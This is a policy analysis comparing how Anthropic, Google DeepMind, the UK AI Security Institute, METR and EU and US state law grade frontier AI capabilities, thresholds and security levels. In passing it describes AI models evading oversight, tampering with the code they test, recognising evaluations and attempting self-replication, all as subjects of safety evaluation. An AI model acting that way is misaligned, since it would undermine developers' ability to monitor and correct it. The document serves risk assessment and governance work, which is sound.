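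The Risk Report also rates all four dangers in the same words, so Anthropic in effect has a shared scale for risk, though it gave up its shared scale for safeguards. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", and the risks from sabotage and non-novel weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated novel weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. The Next Web reported that Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low" in August. These ratings take safeguards into account and are closer to what a board or a government wants to compare. But the February summary attaches no probabilities to the words, so readers cannot tell how much worse "low" is than "very low", or whether the experts on each danger use the words in the same way.

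### Doubts about the biological thresholds

Anthropic openly doubts that it can tell when a model has crossed a biological threshold. By February 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic, like OpenAI, could not make a strong argument that the risk from a given model was either low or high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company called this situation the "zone of ambiguity" and said its thresholds in general had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected.

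Anthropic responded by taking precautions. Under version 2.2, if it could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. In its May 2025 report on activating ASL-3, Anthropic said it had decided to apply the protections to its next leading model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready before they were needed, and expected to need practice. OpenAI took a similar approach to its High biological ratings, so neither company's labels necessarily show that a model was measured to have crossed a threshold. Anthropic also identified a political drawback. It had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but "we cannot rule it out" turned out to be a weak argument for action.

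The threshold for novel weapons has a different problem, because Anthropic has changed what it measures. In 2025 the corresponding CBRN-4 threshold covered several kinds of help to a state programme, including designing new weapons, speeding up existing work and lowering technical barriers. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic described the danger as moderately resourced groups deploying novel weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. In May 2026 it revised the threshold to "better track the threat model of concern". The threshold now covers only the replacement of scarce experts, and the weapons need only be able to cause consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19.

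The new threshold requires less harm but counts fewer kinds of help. A model that greatly sped up a team that already had a world-leading specialist might not meet it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz calls replacing experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that path. According to a report carried by Webull, an investment platform, in August Anthropic stopped short of saying its models could replace these experts.

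The change also complicates any comparison with OpenAI, whose Critical level in biology depends partly on whether a model can help an expert develop a novel threat. The two companies may be describing much the same model if a recent PhD counts as an expert, but if only a world-leading specialist does, OpenAI's threshold covers models that help such a specialist and Anthropic's covers models that could replace one.

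### No threshold for cyber

None of the four thresholds covers cyberattacks by users, so the Responsible Scaling Policy has no equivalent of OpenAI's High and Critical levels for cyber. A Claude model that could break into almost any network would not cross a threshold for that reason alone, although this ability would matter to Anthropic's assessment of sabotage, which includes the possibility that a model might insert and exploit security flaws.

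In version 2.2, Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability for "ongoing assessment". The concern was that models could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by discovering new chains of zero-day exploits. Anthropic set no threshold because it did not yet know where to put one or what safeguards to attach to it. It also thought stricter safeguards might be unnecessary, since defenders could use similar capabilities. It planned to consult experts, test its models and consider restricting access to any models with advanced cyber skills.

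Anthropic's general criteria for prioritising dangers suggest a further reason for omitting cyber. The company focuses on dangers that could do great damage and are highly likely, and gives less priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless AI seems likely to change the pattern. The policy generally uses "catastrophic risk" to mean something as severe as an existential threat or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Cyberattacks are common, but none has done harm on that scale. Mowshowitz says he understands the argument that cyber is "insufficiently catastrophic on its own", but finds the omission odd "even now" and thinks that in practice Anthropic needs to deal with it.

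His objection is stronger because Anthropic does deal with cyber elsewhere. According to Anthropic's announcement, the Frontier Compliance Framework it wrote to satisfy California's frontier AI law covers cyber offence and has a tiered system for evaluating capabilities. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed legislation that would require developers to test for four categories of risk, including offensive cyber operations. It also sorts requests to its Fable 5 model into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign, and blocks, monitors or allows them accordingly, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported. These categories apply to users' requests rather than to the model's level of capability.

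Outsiders can easily miss that Anthropic's main safety policy has no cyber threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) says that every member company has published a framework that identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. This is true of Anthropic, a member, if one counts its compliance framework or the old list of capabilities under assessment.

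### A threshold met by forecast

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported that it did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, to have met the threshold for automated research, "though this assessment is uncertain". In an amended prospectus the next day, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold as a company, basing this determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the two documents.

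The statements are compatible because the threshold applies to a trend across models and allows Anthropic to "observe or expect" the doubling. Allowing forecasts makes sense because by the time a new model's test scores show that research has sped up, the research has already happened. Anthropic's threshold therefore differs from OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, which depends on how much a particular model helps the company's researchers. OpenAI's Critical level does include a measure of speed, but it requires five times the 2024 pace rather than a doubling.

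Outsiders would have struggled to determine for themselves whether a model had crossed the threshold. Even before the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) conceded on its policy page that confidently ruling out AI R&D-4 required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In August it put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with access to a private version of the report, agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. That is so close to two that small differences in method could change the conclusion. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed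 the threshold.

When a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic must obtain a full external review of any Risk Report that covers the model and leaves out information an outside researcher would need. It has also promised to delay development if necessary when it has a clear lead over its competitors, or when all its competitors can make strong arguments that their own models are safe. In other cases, Anthropic decides for itself whether to delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. The policy lets Anthropic pause whether or not a model has crossed a threshold, so the pause alone is not evidence that a threshold triggered it.

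### Arguments in place of levels

For the industry as a whole, Anthropic now recommends that a developer whose model crosses a threshold make a "strong argument" that the danger is contained. For non-novel weapons, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. For misaligned AI, it should argue that its systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. At first, it might argue only that the model is not capable enough to carry out such sabotage. As models improve, the argument would need other support, such as close monitoring, limits on what the model can change, and evidence that the model does not tend to deceive.

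This suits the domains better than shared safety levels did. A fixed list of controls for ASL-4 would have had to anticipate both a well-funded weapons team and a model that tampers with its successor, probably years in advance. A developer making an argument for its safeguards can choose protections that address each danger and change them when they stop working.

However, outsiders lose a common standard. They could previously compare two models by checking whether both had ASL-3 protections, at least while Anthropic published a list of them. Now they must compare arguments, which requires expertise, access to the evidence and some agreement on how strong an argument must be. Anthropic concedes that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, and governments to harmonise their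 standards of evidence.

External review is a start, but it has given the public little to compare so far. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could speed up its competitors. That may well be justified, since publishing ways to accelerate AI research could undermine safety, but readers have to trust METR's judgement. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, welcomed the greater transparency of the new reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but noted that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

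The flexibility also makes it easier to move a threshold as a model approaches it. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a line but seemed harmless, Anthropic or another leading developer would change the line or find a way to ignore the crossing. He also expects them to treat an obviously dangerous model as over the line even if it technically was not. He would rather they honoured thresholds even when doing so seemed pointless, because commitments exist for such cases. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone involved in the policy, points out that Anthropic could always revise its commitments, and that people who thought it had bound itself were mistaken. GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments that the company would not follow in practice.

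Both points are fair, but frequent revision makes models harder to compare. Anthropic changed its automated-research threshold in April and July 2026 and its novel-weapons threshold in May. Anyone comparing a Claude model from February with one from August needs to check which version of the policy applied to each, even if both crossed a threshold with the same name.

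## Google DeepMind: "level 1" with different security requirements

Google DeepMind still numbers its levels, but all of them are level 1. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which replaced version 3.0 on 17 April, has one "level 1" each for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and two for AI research. Google recommends stronger protection against theft for some of these levels than for others.

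All five are Critical Capability Levels. Each marks the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route if nobody took precautions. In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover harm that is "significant" but not severe. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post that Google updated the same day, explains that these should help the company spot less extreme risks sooner. There are two so far, one for CBRN weapons and one for "Stealth and Situational Awareness". A model reaches the second if it can work out enough about its surroundings, and evade basic oversight well enough, that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

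Google sets an alert threshold slightly below a critical level, as a warning that models may reach that level before the next full assessment.

### From a test to a decision

Google assesses a new frontier model against the levels before first releasing it outside the company, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It repeats the assessment for a materially more capable version if the gain could undermine the case for accepting the risk. Testers try to give the model the tools and computing power that an attacker might add. For the research levels, Google may also look at how fast its own work is going, because it does not expect outsiders to try much harder than it does to speed up AI research with its models.

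If the model doesn't reach a critical level, Google considers the risk acceptable. If the model sets off an alert, experts estimate how far it is from the critical level and Google plans a response, which usually includes extra protections. But if they find that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold instead.

A model that reaches a level needs adequate security for its weights and adequate safeguards on its use. Google tests the safeguards and estimates the residual risk. For a critical level, it must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is now acceptable. In the misuse domains, Google requires a safety case only before an external release. In research, it also requires one before risky internal uses, such as having the model automate research or build the company's security systems. For the stealth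 level, Google can instead show that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous.

An internal "governance function" makes the final decision, and Google concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI's team, welcomes the tracked levels but objects that the framework does not specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

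### Five levels with the same number

Google DeepMind (2025) began recommending a security level for each critical level in February 2025, to show where preventing theft matters most. These are the current recommendations.

| Critical level | What the model does | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift level 1 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | 2+ |
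| Cyber uplift level 1 | Helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory) | Changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | 2+ |
| Research acceleration level 1 | Has already helped AI progress to speed up substantially from historical rates | 3 |
| Research automation level 1 | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |

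The security levels come from RAND, an American research organisation, which grades the protection of model weights by the attackers it would probably stop. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity": amateurs (OC1), professional hackers looking for easy targets (OC2), criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3), leading cyber powers on routine operations (OC4), and the same powers on their top priorities (OC5). Each security level should stop the class with the same number, so level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders.

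Google added level 2+, which supplements RAND's level 2 with measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Version 3.1 raised the security requirement for the three misuse levels from 2 to 2+. Level 3 may add controls that prevent anyone from accessing the weights alone, and level 4 may isolate the weights further. Google adopts RAND's goals for each level but not its lists of concrete measures, so two companies could both report "level 3" security but have different measures in place.

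Google does not bind itself to the numbers in the table. It describes them as the minimum the whole industry should adopt, and says they will do little good if only some companies follow them. It may accept weaker security for a model if, for example, the protection matches that of similarly capable models, or if it decides the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

### Why the security differs

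Google recommends the same security for CBRN and cyber, but for nearly opposite reasons. Some CBRN attacks are hard to defend against, so a leak of the weights could be highly damaging. But the people whom the model would help most have few resources, and Google thinks they are unlikely to be able to mount a theft as skilled as an OC3 group's. In cyber, the model might attract well-resourced states, which are much more capable thieves. But Google expects automated cyber-defence and social adaptation to limit the damage after a theft, so it concludes that the benefits of stronger security would probably not outweigh the harm to innovation.

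The argument about weapons assumes that the thief is also the eventual user. But a criminal syndicate could steal the weights and sell them or post them online, which would give people with few resources access to the model. Level 2+ offers some protection against such syndicates, which is a good reason for the recent increase, but the limited skills of the final users do not show that 2+ is enough.

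The argument about cyber has some support. *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind used agents built on its Carbon model to prove security guarantees for libsignal, the code library behind the Signal messaging app. Work like this can remove whole classes of flaw before an attacker finds them. However, defenders also have to install the repairs, which may take months at a hospital with old equipment. Google is in effect accepting that a capable state might steal a level 1 cyber model, and betting that the rest of the world could adapt in time.

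Research automation needs security level 4 because a thief with enough computing power could use the model to build much more powerful ones, and soon have capabilities far beyond those in the other critical levels. Google says this could be catastrophic if nobody had an effective defence, and recommends exceptional security despite the cost. Research acceleration poses a milder version of the same danger. Google expects the speed-up to come from models working inside a company's systems, which would make the weights alone less useful to a thief, so it recommends level 3.

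The security recommendations therefore depend on the damage a theft could do, the skill of the likely thieves, the prospects for defence and the cost of protection. Two levels with the same recommended security need not be equally dangerous, and a level may need stronger security because theft matters more there, not because ordinary misuse does more harm. On the response test, the misuse levels match one another in security but differ from the research levels.

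The number 1 only marks a level's place in its own domain's list, and no list currently has a level 2. The research domain has two levels numbered 1, and Google recommends stronger security for one than for the other. Treating the number as a rank would put research automation on a par with cyber uplift, although Google recommends security two steps higher for automation.

### Uneven definitions

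Google's misuse levels each require added expected harm "at severe scale", measured against a world without generative AI, so in principle they are closer to passing the harm test than OpenAI's High levels are. But Google gives no figure for "severe", whereas OpenAI gives numbers of deaths and dollars. The GovAI post makes a related complaint about the two CBRN levels, which are nearly identical except that one refers to "significant" harm and the other to "severe" harm. Without a boundary between the two words, outsiders cannot tell how far apart the levels are.

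Neither research level specifies an amount of harm. The acceleration level depends on how much research has already sped up, so a model that could greatly accelerate research would not reach it until somebody had used the model that way. Anthropic's threshold for automated research, by contrast, allows for forecasts. Google's automation level depends on whether a model can automate the work of "any team". This could mean replacing at least one team, or replacing whichever team Google picks, which is far more demanding.

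Google has no tracked level for cyber or harmful manipulation, though it says it may add more tracked levels as its analysis develops. The gap in cyber is odd because cyberattacks that do significant but not severe harm are common, while CBRN attacks of any size are rare. A model that helped criminals shut down one hospital after another would not reach any cyber level if the harm fell short of severe.

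The tracked level for misalignment measures whether a model can notice and evade oversight. It isn't a lower step towards the research levels either, because those measure whether a model can speed up or take over research. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, had a separate "Autonomy" domain. The current version divides that subject between stealth and research, and has no level for self-replication.

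### When past misuse changes the safeguards

After Google has assigned a level, it may use evidence of real misuse, the "historical incidence and severity of related events", to judge whether a model's safeguards are adequate. The safeguards must be stronger if the data suggest that people often try to misuse models at that level, and can be weaker if attempts are rare, but the level stays the same either way.

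The reasoning follows from the formula for expected harm. If people make 200 serious attempts a year to misuse a model and its safeguards stop 95% of them, ten get through. If attempts rise to 2,000, the safeguards must stop 99.5% to let only ten through, even though the model has not changed. Google also promises to learn from incidents after release and may revise its safeguards or safety case in response.

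This is a sensible use of evidence that capability tests can't supply, but it works much better for cyber than for biology. Cyberattacks are frequent enough for analysts to count them and notice a change. Biological attacks are so rare that even a long period without one proves little. If attacks of some kind occur independently and at a steady rate, twenty years without one is still compatible with an average of one every seven years, at the usual 95% confidence level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) called its estimates of CBRN harm highly uncertain because historical data are lacking.

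A low count of incidents can also mislead. The first model to reach a level has no record of misuse at that level, so Google would have to extrapolate from weaker models or from attacks without AI. Later, incidents may be rare because the safeguards are working, and relaxing the safeguards could lead to more of them. A company would need to count blocked attempts as well as successful ones, which Google's phrase "attempted misuse" seems to allow.

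For the research levels, Google considers a model's record as well as its users'. If models at a level had often behaved in misaligned ways, for example by tampering with the code they were supposed to test, Google would need stronger safeguards before using another model at that level for the same work.

### When a rival model can already do it

Google may also consider what other public models can do. If another company's model has reached the same misuse level with less effective safeguards, releasing Gemini with better safeguards adds less risk. The level doesn't change, because its baseline is fixed, as with OpenAI's biological ratings.

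OpenAI has a comparable clause, but it must publicly acknowledge any reduction in its safeguards and keep them more protective than the rival's. Google's framework has neither condition. It treats the rival model as one factor among several, including the scale of the release. Looking only at the rival model can be misleading, because an obscure model that takes an expert a week to set up helps criminals less than one that anybody can open in a browser.

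The factor is missing from the corresponding list for the research levels, perhaps because another company's model does not make it safer for Google to let its own model run experiments. In every domain, Google can still take rivals into account when deciding how well to secure the weights.

### Gemini's ratings

In cyber, Gemini models have repeatedly set off the alert without reaching the level. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of the non-profit's comparison of AI companies, describes one such model, apparently Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's tests included hacking exercises at undergraduate, graduate and professional difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) had the same result, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card from August, gives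 a fuller set of ratings.

| Domain | Tracked level | Alert threshold for the critical level | Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Not reached | Reached | Not reached |
| Cyber | None exists | Reached | Not reached |
| Harmful manipulation | None exists | Not reached | Not reached |
| Research and misalignment | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

By then, Google's models had been reaching the cyber alert threshold for more than a year. Google describes alert thresholds as only "marginally" earlier than critical levels, so either progress towards the critical level was slow or the threshold was further from it than "marginally" suggests. The critical level also requires a judgement about expected harm in the world, which is hard to infer from success in hacking exercises.

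The CBRN result is stranger, because Gemini 3.7 Flash set off the alert for severe harm although Google was reasonably confident that it had not reached the tracked level for merely significant harm. If all three thresholds were on one scale, with the alert just below the critical level, a model should pass the tracked level first. Google's explanations are also hard to reconcile. In the critical-level assessment, some expert testers got accurate, usable information from the model for every stage of both scenarios, but in the tracked-level assessment, Google found that it lacked the depth to complete "priority harm journeys". The two assessments may have used different scenarios, but if so, the tracked level is not simply a lower step on the same scale.

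Google kept the model below the critical level because its average score was modest and the experts had to steer it to some details. The second reason is persuasive, since the level concerns people with limited resources, who may not know what to ask. The average score is less reassuring, because a few capable users could do severe harm even if the others did badly.

On stealth, Gemini 3.7 Flash could recognise that it was being tested but could not get around the restrictions. It could complete individual coding tasks but could not link them into a whole research project without human help, so it stayed below the alert for the research levels.

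Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Models were automating some components of the work, but humans remained involved. Those findings put Argon below both research levels as the framework defines them.

In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, announced on 28 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) described Carbon as Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity capabilities. Kovacs reported that Google opened it to paying developers and businesses on 10 November. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index, whose newest Gemini entry was dated 5 November, listed a card for Argon but none for Carbon, so customers could not check there whether Carbon had reached cyber level 1.

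## How governments grade capability: skill tiers, risk tiers and legal definitions of harm

A company that places a model at one of its own capability levels has usually committed to act on that result. Governments tend to keep grading separate from such commitments. Britain measures what models can do but requires nothing of developers when models become more capable. California and New York define the harms they fear and leave companies to work out which capabilities could lead to them. The European Union asks companies to write their own tiers and supervises how companies use them.

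### Skill tiers at the UK's AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 to test advanced models, often before release. It has no legal power to compel developers to share models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), so it depends on their goodwill for access.

AISI grades cyber tasks by the skill and experience a human would need to complete them. An expert-level task typically requires more than ten years' experience. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which AISI published in December 2025, models completed apprentice-level tasks less than 9% of the time in late 2023. Two years later the best models averaged 50%, and in 2025 a model AISI tested completed an expert-level task for the first time. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute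 gives clearest picture yet*, described that task as requiring "up to 10 years of experience" rather than more than ten.

In biology and chemistry, AISI compares models with people who hold or are working towards doctorates. One test covers fixing failed experiments. Human experts scored 44% on the biology questions and 38% on the chemistry questions. A model first beat them in mid-2024, and by late 2025 the best systems' scores were almost 90% higher than the experts' in relative terms, which in biology means a score of a little over 80%. Models overtook the experts in mid-2025 on a harder version that includes photographs like those a confused novice might take, such as colonies growing in a dish.

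AISI has also measured uplift directly, by asking non-experts to write protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the practical effect depends on how many people would succeed without the model. If 10% would have succeeded with the internet alone, using a model raises that to about 34%. If half would have succeeded, it raises that to about 82%. Someone must still carry out a feasible protocol in the laboratory to produce a virus, although AISI reported that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

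The 2025 report tested autonomy through self-replication tasks, including passing the identity checks that banks require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of 11 tests, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. AISI thought these two models were still unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

These results are now out of date, at least in cyber. In 2026 AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results by the length of task a model could complete. Human experts had made timed attempts at over a third of the tasks, and AISI used expert estimates of length for the rest. In February it estimated that the length of task frontier models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The previous November it had estimated a doubling time of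 eight months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did considerably better than either trend predicted.

They also nearly reached the limit of what the test can measure. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) because without a limit the models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a task length. AISI now uses larger simulated networks as harder tests, and by December 2026 GPT-6 Astra had broken into the hardest of them.

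### Whether "expert" means the same thing each time

AISI's tests compare models with different experts in cyber and biology, and use different rules for deciding when a model has caught up. Reports that models have reached expert level in both fields therefore don't show that the models are equally advanced in both, though a minister could easily conclude this.

| Test | Human yardstick | What counts as reaching it |
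|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks by tier | Experience the task requires, over ten years for an expert | Completing tasks in the tier |
| Cyber tasks by length | Time a cyber expert would need | Succeeding 80% of the time at that length |
| Biology and chemistry troubleshooting | Scores of human experts on the same questions | A higher average score |
| Self-replication | None | No human level, only a success rate |

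AISI's headline result in cyber was that a model had completed at least one expert-level task, while in biology it was that models had a higher average score than experts. A model that completed one expert cyber task in twenty would pass the cyber milestone with a 5% success rate, but a biology model must beat experts who score 44%. If AISI had instead announced the first biology question that a model answered correctly and the experts did not, it would probably have made the announcement much earlier.

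The scales also measure different things. Ten years' experience reflects what a person has learned on the job, while a doctorate is a qualification that a biologist may hold without ever having worked with a dangerous virus. The length of a task measures how much work it takes, rather than how much expertise it needs. An experienced hacker might need only twenty minutes to find a flaw that no apprentice would spot, and twenty hours for a dull job that an apprentice could do just as well.

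None of these tests measures how much harm a capability would cause. An expert-level exploit may open a hospital's network or a system nobody uses. Good advice on a failed experiment may help a vaccine researcher or a terrorist, and the terrorist might still lack the materials. AISI says its cyber results do not show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold, or how well these skills would work against defended real-world systems.

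There is still a good case for comparing models with humans. A government official may not know what a 60% benchmark score means, but can imagine what happens when thousands of people acquire the skills of a few specialists. AISI also argues that the time a task takes humans is a more objective measure of difficulty than the alternatives. That seems right within one domain, where a model that moves from apprentice to expert tasks has clearly improved. It is unreliable to compare "expert" levels across domains.

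### METR's hours

METR's time horizon seems to avoid this difficulty because it measures capability in hours instead of ranks. It is the length of task that a model has a given chance of completing, where length means the time a human expert would take. The model itself usually spends much less time on the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times on each task. It then runs a model on each task, generally six times, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.

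If *t* is the human time and *h* is the horizon at 50% reliability, the fitted curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Suppose β is 1 and *h* is eight hours. A two-hour task then has a success chance of 1/(1 + ¼), or 80%, so the same model has a horizon of eight hours at 50% reliability and two hours at 80%. METR usually leads with the 50% figure, while AISI's cyber post concentrates on the 80% one, so their numbers can differ fourfold without any disagreement about the model.

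In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. The paper estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold each year. METR needed the new tasks because its earlier set gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours.

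Hours are more informative than ranked tiers. An "expert" model ranks above an "apprentice" one, but the ranking doesn't show by how much, whereas 27 hours is 27 times as long as one hour. Human time is therefore what Stevens called a ratio scale. The model's ability may not be, because a task that takes people ten times as long need not be ten times as hard for a machine, or harder by any constant amount.

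Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, so every tenfold increase in time adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian instead estimated the shape of the relationship from the data. Difficulty hardly rose between about two minutes and thirty minutes, then rose almost as METR assumes. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A time horizon is better than a rank for tracking one kind of work over time, but the same proportional increase does not always represent the same amount of progress.

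The number of hours is also uncertain. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the small number of tasks alone often leaves an uncertainty of a factor of two in each direction, so a measured horizon of eight hours could be four or sixteen. The human data add further uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time was much steadier, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A government could therefore be more confident in METR's trend than in a rule that took effect at exactly 24 hours.

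METR and AISI also mean different things by "expert". METR's experts average about five years of relevant experience, half of what AISI's top cyber tier typically requires, and they start each task without the background knowledge of someone already on the project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. Its follow-up work found that time horizons also grow exponentially in other kinds of work but differ greatly in length, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all valuable tasks. A 27-hour horizon in software therefore can't be converted into a horizon for laboratory biology.

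Some work cannot be measured by how long it takes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes how METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers judge the results. Staff considered none of the designs useful, though newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. These grades are again ranks, and METR uses them for the kind of judgement that fully automated research would need, while the most precise figures for autonomy cover the tasks that are easiest to check.

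### Risk tiers in the European Code

The EU's Code of Practice goes further than AISI or METR because it connects grades to decisions. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company writes its own capability-based tiers and must include at least one that the model has not reached. It must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, what safeguards it expects to need at each tier, and when it expects a future model to pass the highest tier its models have reached.

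The Code does not require a company's tiers to match across risks or to match another company's. A company may have two tiers for cyber and five for weapons, and the second tier need not be equally dangerous in both. OpenAI's legal framework has three tiers, but a rival could comply with quite different ones.

The rule about an unreached tier usefully prevents a company from ending its scale at the level its current model has reached. But a company could satisfy it by setting the next tier so high that no model would reach it for years. The required forecast helps a little, since a distant date would at least give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, a reason to ask questions.

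Letting companies define their own tiers is reasonable while the science is so unsettled. Anthropic and Google have both rewritten their thresholds in the past year, and a scale fixed in European law would have been much harder to correct. But regulators then receive several scales that they cannot compare, so a list of which companies had reached "tier 2" would mean very little.

Providers can choose whether to sign the Code, but the AI Act binds them either way. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models that breach their duties under the Act, withhold information or refuse access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A model reaching a high tier is not itself an offence. The Act defines systemic risk by serious effects on matters such as public health, safety and fundamental rights, and sets no threshold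 for deaths or financial losses.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

American state law does set numbers. METR published a guide to the new rules for laboratory staff in January 2026, covering California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act along with the European Code. SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come about in one of three ways:

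- The model gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

This sets the same minimum harm for every domain, which few company schemes do precisely. But the routes to that harm differ. For weapons, helping a person is enough, whereas a cyberattack counts under the second route only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directed a model step by step through an attack that caused $2 billion in damage, the harm would be large enough, but the attack might not qualify under that route. A company that followed the statute closely could therefore set its biological threshold at a model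 that helps people and its cyber threshold at one that acts alone, which are quite different levels of capability. The law doesn't define "expert-level" either.

The statute also sets a baseline for uplift by excluding risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that information was already available. Leaving other models out of the baseline avoids the risk creep that a moving baseline allows.

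California lets developers set their own capability levels. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The thresholds may have several tiers, but the law does not specify how many or where they should lie. It also does not specify the probability at which a risk becomes "material". It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, regardless of what the model can do.

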